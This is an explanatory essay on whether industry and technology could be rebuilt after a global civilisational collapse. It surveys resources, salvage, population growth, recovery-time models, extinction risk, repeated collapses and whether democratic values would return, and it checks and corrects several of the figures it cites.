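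Steam engines would be harder to develop without coal. The earliest ones turned less than 1% of the energy in their fuel into useful work, which their owners tolerated because the engines stood at coal mines, where fuel was almost free. In an essay excerpted in *your species cannot reboot its civilizational OS without fossil fuels* (2016), Dartnell wonders whether anyone would have had the chance to test such wasteful prototypes in a world without easily accessible coal.

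However, survivors with a drawing of a better version would not need to build the wasteful one. They might also do without most engines. In another passage of the essay, reprinted in *Can civilisation reboot without fossil fuels?* (2015), he imagines a society that moves from waterwheels and windmills to hydroelectric dams, and travels by electric train and tram. He doubts it could do without combustion engines entirely.

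### Metals, chemicals and machine tools

Survivors would gain most from the ruins by salvaging metal. The world's buildings, vehicles and machines contain roughly 30 billion tonnes of steel, or about four tonnes for each person alive today. If survivors could reach 1% of it, they would have 300 million tonnes, enough to match Britain's 1850 iron output for about 130 years. Melting scrap also takes much less fuel than smelting ore. Thin sheets would rust through within decades, but the rust could be smelted as rich iron ore. Railway lines and heavy girders would last far longer.

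The advantage is even greater for other metals. Miners now dig copper ore that is often less than 1% copper, and *Designing sustainability under Earth-system rate constraints* (2026) points out that poorer ores take more energy to extract and refine. An old power cable is almost pure copper. Nobody in 1800 had any aluminium, and extracting it cheaply from ore takes a lot of electricity, but survivors could melt down window frames and engine blocks over a charcoal fire.

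Survivors would begin chemistry with lime, which is made by roasting limestone or seashells and used in mortar, in sewage treatment and on acid soils. Alkali from wood or seaweed ash would give them soap and help them make paper. Sulphuric acid, which industry uses for fertiliser, batteries and many other products, is harder to make because miners have already taken most of the easily reached sulphur from volcanoes. Rodriguez suggests roasting pyrite, or fool's gold, a common mineral that contains sulphur. Survivors in western Canada could start with the millions of tonnes of pure sulphur that oil and gas companies have piled up as a by-product.

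Survivors could also make nitrogen fertiliser without natural gas. In 1905 a Norwegian company began producing it from air with electric arcs, powered by waterfalls. The method was extremely wasteful, using about 15,000 kilowatt-hours per tonne of nitric acid. Rodriguez's windmill could power the production of just over 3 tonnes of acid a year, enough nitrogen for about ten hectares at today's average rate of use. A large dam could supply a whole region, but farmers with little electricity would do better to plant beans and clover, which add nitrogen to the soil.

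Survivors would need accurate tools to make accurate machine parts. James Watt patented his improved steam engine in 1769 but struggled for years to get a cylinder round enough to hold steam. The ironmaster John Wilkinson solved the problem in the mid-1770s with a machine he had designed for boring cannon. Survivors would find lathes, drills and gauges in workshops all over the world, and could drive many of the machines with a belt from a waterwheel. A heavy lathe might work for centuries if it were kept greased and under a sound roof. Its hardened cutting tools would wear out much sooner, and a small town may not have the metallurgy to replace them.

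### Electricity and enough people to use it

A generator spins a magnet near a coil of wire, so anyone with scrap copper, magnets and a decent manual could build a crude one. During the Bosnian War, civilians built floating river generators from car alternators. Nearly all of the world's more than one billion vehicles have an alternator. Existing dams would be even more valuable, because the concrete is the hardest part to replace and could outlast several sets of turbines. Long-distance transmission would come later, and computers much later.

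Cars would remain a luxury. Drivers could burn alcohol or gas from heated wood, as many Europeans did during the world wars, but fuelling each car with alcohol would take a vast area of land. Tyres would be even harder to supply, because natural rubber comes from a few parts of the tropics. A workshop in Europe could make new ones only if someone shipped rubber there.

That kind of trade and specialist work both require a large population. A village of 500 can keep a blacksmith busy, but a maker of ball bearings needs customers in hundreds of towns. If 800,000 survivors grew by 1% a year, the rate in the earlier example with six births per woman, they would take about 200 years to reach 6 million, roughly the population of England in 1750. Starting from 8,000, it would take about 660 years. Those 6 million might still be scattered over several continents.

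A larger population would also need more food. Rodriguez describes a trap in which farmers grow barely enough to live on, so nobody risks a harvest on a new method, and the population stays too small to produce many new ideas. He doubts that the trap would last, since survivors would have books that explain better farming. A commenter adds that more expensive fuel and minerals might slow economic growth below population growth, which would keep people poor indefinitely rather than just delay recovery. For example, if output grew by 0.5% a year and population by 1%, income per person would halve in about 140 years. Hunger would then return and slow population growth.

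### Would industry arise again?

Farming began in many places, but industry began only once, in eighteenth-century Britain. *Why No Roman Industrial Revolution?* (2022) argues that this was a change in kind, from an organic economy to one that ran on minerals, and that industry then spread from Britain largely because the world was already connected. Rodriguez argues that in such a world we would expect only one industrial revolution even if industry were easy to start, because other countries would copy the first before starting their own. The fact that it happened only once is therefore poor evidence of how hard industry is to start.

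Some historians think other societies came close to industrializing. Under the Northern Song dynasty, from 960 to 1127, China had movable type, blast furnaces, the magnetic compass, water-powered textile machines and ships that could carry hundreds of tons of freight. Registered households rose from 6.2 million in 980 to 17.5 million in 1101, an increase of 182% (not the 280% given in a passage that Rodriguez quotes). Salt sales grew by about 1% a year, which supports these figures because rich and poor people buy similar amounts of salt. Food production grew even faster. According to Rodriguez, growth stalled when the Song dynasty fell in the thirteenth century. Rome had long-distance trade, property rights and rising demand for consumer goods, and it burned some coal, but its economy never came to depend on coal.

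What survivors could expect depends on why Britain succeeded, and historians disagree about that.

| Explanation of Britain's success | What it would mean after a collapse |
|---|---|
| Growing markets | Industry would probably return once population and trade recovered |
| Plentiful coal and the profits of empire | Much would depend on the remaining coal |
| High wages and cheap energy, which made machines worth buying | Workers would be scarce, but energy might not be cheap |
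| Science and a culture of invention | Books could preserve the methods, if people still valued them |
| A government that backed factory owners against workers | It could go either way |

Rodriguez notes that the economic historian Gregory Clark found the wage gains after the Black Death had disappeared within about a century, and other countries had the plague without industrialising. Both points count against tracing the high wages back to the plague, as some writers do.

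These are all theories of how people came to invent industry. Survivors would only have to copy it, and they would know it was possible, so one of Rodriguez's commenters thinks poor countries catching up with rich ones would be a better comparison. China cut the share of its workers in farming from about 80% to 25% in roughly 50 years. But China could buy machines and learn from countries that already had industry, so survivors' position would be somewhere between that of eighteenth-century Britain and that of modern China.

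After a disaster caused by technology, people might decide against rebuilding industry. Rodriguez thinks this could slow recovery a little but not stop it, because stopping it would require every group to refuse for as long as the species lasted. Any group that gave in would gain better tools and weapons than its neighbours.

### Rodriguez's waiting-time model

To estimate how long industry might take to return, Rodriguez imagines running history again and again from the start of farming. She assumes that the wait for the right conditions follows an *exponential distribution*, which suits an event that is equally likely to happen in any year. The chance that industry has appeared within t years is

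P(T ≤ t) = 1 − exp(−t/m)

where T is the waiting time and m is its average. Rodriguez uses an average of 10,000 years, close to the time that Britain actually took. The formula then gives a 90% range of about 500 to 30,000 years, as she reports.

She describes this as a case in which half of all histories industrialise as soon as ours did, but with her average of 10,000 years, 63% (1 − exp(−1)) would industrialise within 10,000 years. For 50%, the average would have to be about 14,400 years, with a range of 740 to 43,000. Her pessimistic case, in which only 10% industrialise that soon, is roughly right, with an average of about 90,000 years and a range of 4,400 to 280,000.

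Rodriguez then estimates how much faster survivors would be than people who had to invent everything.

| Influence | Speed compared with the first time |
|---|---|
| Natural resources and leftover equipment | 0.5 to 1.5 times |
| Surviving knowledge | 1.1 to 2 times |
| Population and health | 1.1 to 3 times |
| Institutions and values | 5 to 10 times |
| Distrust of technology | 0.9 to 1 times |
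| All together | 2.7 to 90 times |

She says she added these numbers, but her figure of 3 to 90 comes from multiplying them. She divides the average waits by that figure to get her final estimates of 100 to 3,700 years as a best guess and 1,000 to 33,000 years in the pessimistic case.

These ranges leave out the role of chance, which the exponential distribution was meant to capture. If we divide her whole 90% range instead of the average, the best guess becomes 6 years to 11,000 years and the pessimistic case about 50 years to 100,000 years. No one could rebuild an industrial economy in six years. The model allows it because it treats industrialisation as a single chance event, when survivors would have to complete several steps in order. With four steps averaging 2,500 years each, the range for the first industrialisation would narrow from 500–30,000 years to about 3,400–19,000, while the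 average stayed the same.

The result also depends heavily on institutions and values, such as property rights and the scientific method. Rodriguez calls her view of their effect very speculative. If these institutions and values gave survivors no advantage, the best guess would be 1,100 to 18,000 years. Her lower figure of 100 years is hard to believe after a disaster that left only 800,000 people, because they would need longer than that just to rebuild their numbers.

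Rodriguez warns that parts of the draft are probably substantially wrong, and she now thinks permanent stagnation is somewhat more likely than she did when she wrote it. Her recovery times are best used to see which assumptions matter.

### How long each stage took before

Jehn, who led the review of refuges, has estimated recovery times from how long each stage took in the past. He allows about 2,000 years for the move from hunting and gathering to early farming, or perhaps 500 if survivors had not lost everything. His estimate for the next stage, up to a complex pre-industrial society, relies on Seshat, a databank of past societies. In its data on 23 regional histories, complexity typically rose for around 2,500 years before levelling off. The last stage, to an industrial society, took about 500 years, judging by how the share of workers in farming fell in today's rich countries.

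| Where survivors start | Stages still to complete | Typical time to regain industry |
|---|---|---|
| Hunting and gathering | All three | About 5,000 years (range 3,400 to 8,500) |
| Early farming | Two | About 3,000 years |
| Pre-industrial society with towns and crafts | One | About 500 years |

These times come from societies that succeeded in a favourable climate, so they don't show how likely success would be. Jehn is fairly confident that survivors would get back to a pre-industrial society within a few thousand years if the Earth was not too badly damaged, but he is much less confident about the last stage. He doesn't account for survivors using books or scrap metal, which might make recovery much faster.

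Some of Rodriguez's commenters are far more optimistic than either of them. One expects recovery to take about 200 years even if survivors start from hunting and gathering. They would reach something like ancient Athens in the first hundred years, then rebuild industry in the second hundred by copying old machines and diagrams. Another commenter expects twentieth-century technology within ten years of most collapses, but a third replies that the cheap resources behind that technology would be gone. The shorter estimates are believable if millions of people can still farm and read and have a working dam nearby, but much less believable for a few thousand people who have lost both skills.

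## Repeated catastrophes and estimates of long-run recovery

Recovery times matter because the survivors' descendants would have to survive as a population until they finished rebuilding. Until then, they could not deflect an asteroid or make vaccines, and some weapons from before the collapse might still work. If they died out first, or collapsed again whenever they made progress, industry would never return. Both possibilities raise P(N | T, C, D, not X), the last factor in the stagnation branch.

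### Living through the wait

If the risk of extinction stays at 1 in M every year, the chance of surviving for T years is about

exp(−T/M)

Rodriguez assumes a natural extinction risk of 1 in 870,000 a year. Survivors would then have a 99.99% chance of lasting through a recovery of 100 years, and a 96% chance of lasting through one of 33,000 years, her longest estimate. The table adds two higher estimates of natural risk and a hypothetical risk of 1 in 1,000.

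| Years until recovery | 1 in 870,000 a year | 1 in 87,000 a year | 1 in 14,000 a year | 1 in 1,000 a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |
| 1,000 | 99.9% | 99% | 93% | 37% |
| 3,700 | 99.6% | 96% | 77% | 2% |
| 33,000 | 96% | 68% | 9% | Almost 0 |

Rodriguez's figures for the lowest risk are almost the same, at 97% to 99.99%. At a risk of 1 in 14,000, though, her figure for the longest recovery is 32%, not 9%. Her numbers fit a different formula, M ÷ (M + T), which is correct if T is the average and the actual recovery time follows an exponential distribution. Some populations would then recover early, before a disaster struck.

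All three natural rates come from *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* (Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall, 2019), which bases them on how long humans have lasted. Our species is at least 200,000 years old. With a yearly extinction risk of 1 in 87,000, it would have had a one in ten chance of lasting that long, and with a risk of 1 in 14,000, the chance would have been about one in a million. The genus *Homo* is about two million years old, and a one in ten chance of lasting that long corresponds to a yearly risk of 1 in 870,000.

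These are upper bounds, so the true natural risk could be much lower than Rodriguez assumes. But her figure relies on the weaker test and the longer record. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues' one-in-a-million test, applied to the genus, rules out only risks above 1 in 140,000. Several species of *Homo* also died out during those two million years.

As with the disputed ancient bottleneck, our survival could bias the evidence. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues tested this with several models of how a species becomes able to study its own past. If that ability arises by chance, the bias changes the bounds by less than a factor of two. If the risk of extinction were high, the few species that survived to develop science would mostly have done so early, so their histories would be short. The bias becomes serious only if science takes a nearly fixed time of about 200,000 years to develop, which they find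 implausible.

The bounds apply only if survivors face no more natural danger than early humans did. That may be untrue in the first centuries, when survivors could be few and the climate damaged. Large eruptions could also set them back without killing everyone. By one estimate, supereruptions happen every 17,000 years on average, which would mean about an 86% chance of at least one during a 33,000-year recovery. The worst eruption of the past two million years happened about 74,000 years ago, and archaeologists have found that people in South Africa thrived both before and after it.

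### Leftover weapons and a second collapse

Human-made risks could be far higher than natural ones. President Kennedy put the odds of nuclear war during the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962 at between one in three and even. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues point out that if one nuclear war in a thousand caused extinction, the risk of extinction that year was more than four times their highest bound on natural risk.

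Survivors who had lost industry would probably face less danger from leftover weapons as time passed, because nuclear warheads need regular maintenance and stored viruses would spoil once freezers lost power. If these weapons create a yearly extinction risk that starts at h and fades exponentially, with an average life of L years, the chance of surviving them is exp(−hL), however long recovery takes. With h at 1 in 1,000 and L at 50 years, that chance is 95%. If the yearly risk stayed at 1 in 1,000, only 37% of such populations would survive a thousand years.

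The risk might persist after a partial collapse. In GiveWell's *The long-term significance of reducing global catastrophic risks* (2015), Nick Beckstead describes a "risky stall" in which scientific progress stops for decades or longer. People could still use and spread the dangerous technology they had, but might not develop defences against it. He thinks the danger would be greatest if the first catastrophe happened when much more powerful weapons existed, such as the next generation of biological weapons.

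A second collapse could delay recovery even if it killed relatively few people. Suppose rebuilding takes T years without interruption, and each year there is a probability c of a disaster that sends everyone back to the start. The average time to recovery is then

(exp(cT) − 1) ÷ c

Jehn's typical recovery times are 500 years for survivors who start from a pre-industrial society, 3,000 from early farming and 5,000 from hunting and gathering. With c at 1 in 1,000, repeated catastrophes would raise these to averages of about 650, 19,000 and 147,000 years. At Rodriguez's natural rate, the delay would cut the hunter-gatherers' chance of recovering before extinction from 99% to 85%. The formula is too pessimistic if disasters strike only some regions, because the others could keep going and later teach their neighbours.

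### A thousand years of collapse and renewal

Blanco, Haqq-Misra and Profitiliotis (2026), in *Projections of Earth's Technosphere*, simulated repeated collapses in ten imagined futures, with 200 runs of 1,000 years for each. In the model, an active society gains a fixed amount of technology and uses up a fixed amount of resources each year. It collapses when the resources run out or a random shock strikes. It then loses part of its technology, lies dormant for some years, and restarts with a fraction of its original resources.

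In the first future, an authoritarian government rules a world short of resources. The society starts with 400 units of resources and uses 1.2 a year. Without shocks, this stock lasts 333 years. The society then lies dormant for 40 years and restarts with 15% of the original stock, or 60 units, which last 50 years. This 90-year cycle repeats until the end of the simulation, so the society is active for about 683 of the 1,000 years, or 68%. Many of those active years come from the large first stock. If the simulation went on indefinitely, the active share would approach 50 ÷ 90, or 56%.

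"Active" means only that the society has resources left. Technology in this future grows by 0.2% of its starting level each active year and falls by 40% in every collapse. By year 1,000, it would be at about 17% of its starting level. People living then might not consider their society recovered.

The model's shocks have a 0.3% chance of striking in any active year. With these shocks, the first collapse comes after about 210 years on average, and there are almost ten collapses in all. Seven of the ten futures collapse in every run, and their average active share ranges from 38% to 91%. Two futures cannot collapse because the researchers gave them no shocks and no loss of resources.

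Blanco and colleagues then varied one number at a time. In all but one of the futures that always collapsed, the rate of resource use and the size of the refill had the largest effects. In the remaining one, shocks mattered most. Small changes near a threshold could move a society from mostly dormant to mostly active. In the example without shocks, halving resource use raises the active share from 68% to 88%, and doubling the refill raises it to 80%. Halving the dormant period also raises it to 80%, so the ranking depends partly on how far the researchers varied each number.

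The study's values for how deep a collapse goes, how long dormancy lasts and how much returns are, by its own account, "not based on empirical observation" and were chosen to fit the stories of the ten futures. A dormant period of 40 years is far shorter than most estimates of recovery after a global collapse. If dormancy lasted 500 years, the society would be active for only 38% of the first thousand years and 9% of the time after its first stock ran out.

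The model also does not allow for extinction, and every restart gets the same refill, however many came before it. It can therefore show how fast a society could use up its resources, but it cannot estimate the chance of extinction or permanent stagnation.

### When each attempt starts with less

*Modelling civilisation beyond a catastrophe* includes both extinction and a gradual loss of resources. Its stages run from a struggle for survival through pre-industrial and industrial society to a "time of perils", in which people have weapons that could destroy their civilisation. The later stages are settlement of several planets and finally of other star systems, which the model treats as safe. A society moves between stages with set probabilities, and can fall back from the time of perils or die out.

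In the simplest model, these probabilities stay the same after every collapse. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each industrial society has a 30% chance of reaching safety, a 10% chance of extinction and a 60% chance of collapsing and starting again. The chance of eventually reaching safety is then 0.3 ÷ (0.3 + 0.1), or 75%. A collapse doesn't change this chance, because the next society starts with the same probabilities.

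In a second version, the odds can get worse with each collapse. The first society to rebuild might still have usable coal, but later ones probably would not, and phosphorus might run short by the second or third attempt. If the chance of reaching safety halves after each collapse, and the chance of another collapse rises by the same amount, the first society's descendants have a 45% chance of eventually reaching safety. After one collapse this falls to 25%, so a single collapse would destroy nearly half of humanity's chance of reaching safety, even if industry came back.

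The speed of this decline affects what people should do now. If it is fast, humanity has a limited number of attempts to rebuild, so saving coal and metals for later societies may do more good than helping the first one recover quickly. A nuclear war would be worse than a pandemic that killed as many people, because it would destroy materials that several later societies could have used. If the decline is slow, humanity could have hundreds of attempts, and even small lasting harms, such as new diseases that never disappear, would add up.

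A third version models the time of perils year by year, so it also includes minor setbacks. If the yearly risk of a major collapse is 0.2%, a depression that delayed progress by ten years would add about 2% to the risk of collapsing before people settled other planets. If a collapse cut the chance of success by a fifth, the depression would reduce that chance by about 0.4%.

The essay gives no estimates of the real probabilities. It also ignores the time between attempts, although forests could regrow over thousands of years. *Modelling the odds of recovery from civilizational collapse* (MichaelA, 2020) had proposed asking experts for such estimates. Michael Wiebe replied that the results would depend almost entirely on the assumptions. This is a fair criticism of any single answer, but a model could still help people identify which assumption they disagree about.

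### What the published estimates measure

Published estimates are often of different things. Ladish (2020) summarised several months of work on how collapses might unfold in *Update on civilizational collapse research*. In *Odds of recovering values after collapse?*, Aldred (2022) was mainly interested in values but also judged whether technology would return. Ord's estimate in *The Precipice* covers any existential catastrophe caused by nuclear war, including extinction and unrecoverable collapse, which *Civilizational collapse* lists as two of his three main types.

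The Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in 2022 in which experts and people with good forecasting records estimated risks up to 2100. The institute counted humanity as extinct if fewer than 5,000 people were left, and it did not ask whether a larger group of survivors would rebuild.

| Source | What it takes as given | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| GiveWell | A catastrophe that kills hundreds of millions | Full recovery significantly more likely than not |
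| Ladish | A collapse in which key technologies are lost for a time | Usually complete recovery within decades to a couple of centuries |
| Aldred | 90% of people dead | Technology almost certain to return |
| MacAskill, *What We Owe the Future* | An extreme catastrophe with survivors | Recovery likely, with lost coal a major worry |
| Rodriguez | Survivors who have lost farming and industry, and face only natural risks | 97% to 99.99% chance of recovery |
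| Ord | Nothing: covers the next 100 years | 1 in 1,000 chance of existential catastrophe from nuclear war |
| Tournament, skilled forecasters | Nothing: covers the period to 2100 | 4% chance that nuclear war kills a tenth of humanity, 0.07% that it causes extinction |
| Tournament, experts | Nothing: covers the period to 2100 | 8% and 0.55% |

The skilled forecasters' figures in the tournament suggest that about 2% of nuclear catastrophes would cause extinction, and the experts' figures suggest 7%. These percentages are rough because each comes from dividing one median by another, and different people may have given the two medians. If the chance of a major nuclear war this century were 5%, Ord's estimate of 1 in 1,000 would imply a 2% chance of existential catastrophe per war.

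Denkenberger and colleagues compared ways of protecting the future using surveys about how much a catastrophe would reduce humanity's long-term potential. A respondent who expected industry to return under a permanent dictatorship could give a very pessimistic answer, so the results do not measure the chance of technical recovery.

The optimistic estimates are not independent. Rodriguez drew heavily on conversations with Dartnell and with the researcher Haydn Belfield. MacAskill guided the wider project and used some of Rodriguez's research in his book, and Aldred's question came partly from talks with Belfield. Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence than agreement among separate groups would be.

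### Why recovery might or might not be only a matter of time

Optimists can argue that survivors would have many chances to rebuild industry and need to succeed only once. In a discussion of *Civilization Re-Emerging After a Catastrophic Collapse*, Manheim adds that survivors, unlike early inventors, would know that progress was possible. Even if industry had only a 1% chance of returning each century, it would have a 96% chance of returning within 33,000 years.

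That calculation assumes the chance does not shrink. If it started at 1% and became 2% smaller each century, survivors would have only about a 39% chance of ever succeeding, however long they waited. *Fruit-picking as an existential risk* argues that the chance inevitably declines from one civilisation to the next, because each uses the easiest resources first. Even without industry, people would slowly use up scrap metal, and books and machines would decay.

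Historians also disagree about whether modern science was bound to arise. David Christian told Beckstead that the use of fossil fuels was essentially inevitable for a species that could pass on so much knowledge. He noted that Afro-Eurasia, the Americas, Australasia and the Pacific had developed along similar paths with little contact. Joel Mokyr thought industry needed an unusual European culture of experiment and doubt, and that without it nobody would have invented computers or antibiotics. If Mokyr is right, having more time might not help survivors rebuild industry much unless they kept that culture alive.

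The arguments that humanity would recover from a first collapse are stronger than the arguments that it wouldn't. The case for recovery is much weaker after a fourth or fifth collapse, when most of the leftover coal, metal and books could be gone.

Beckstead does not settle the dispute, but he thinks catastrophes that leave survivors are much more likely than those that kill everyone, except perhaps when AI is the cause. If they were 50 times as likely, for example, a 2% chance of never recovering would make them as great a threat to humanity's future as direct extinction.

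### Would a rebuilt society have worse values?

A society could regain its factories and still be cruel or oppressive. Beckstead notes that democracy, religious tolerance and the abolition of slavery became widespread only in the past few centuries, and nobody is sure why. No disaster in that time has killed more than about 5% of the world's people, so there is little evidence that this progress would survive a much larger one. In *Better Futures*, MacAskill (2025) expects a post-catastrophe culture to be less cooperative, trusting, impartial and open-minded than today's.

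*Would democracy and good values recover after civilisational collapse?* (OscarD, 2026) gives reasons to think democracy could recover. The places most likely to survive a nuclear winter, such as Australia, New Zealand and southern South America, are unusually democratic. Ruthless people might do well in the first weeks, but groups that cooperate would probably do better over several years. People would also remember democracy for generations, and democratic societies might grow faster than their rivals.

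OscarD also used the AI model Claude to score 74 past civilisations and counted about four independent origins of democracy: in Greece, in India, among the Iroquois, and among the Tlaxcalans of Mexico. If every new society had the same 4 in 74 chance of developing democracy, there would be about an 86% chance that at least one of 36 separate societies would do so. OscarD admits that the count is weak evidence because it is hard to judge how democratic ancient societies were. If only one of the 36 became a democracy, the others might conquer it.

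Aldred asked people to imagine 100 worlds in which 90% of humanity dies and technology later recovers fully, and expected long-run values to be worse than ours in 50 of them, similar in 20 and better in 30. One commenter guessed that values would be better in 55 and worse in 45, while another expected them to be worse in 69 and better in 1. Much of the disagreement is about whether humanity has been lucky in the values it has developed so far. If today's values are unusually good, a new start would probably produce worse ones, but if they are about average, survivors who kept some of them could end up with better values than ours.

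These informal guesses from a handful of people do not support any particular number. OscarD's argument about geography is a good reason to doubt that democracy would disappear everywhere, but it applies less well to a pandemic, which might spare different countries. In a reply to OscarD, Denkenberger warns that even if good values would eventually return, a worldwide dictatorship could make itself permanent first, or people could build advanced AI while their values were worse and lock those values in.
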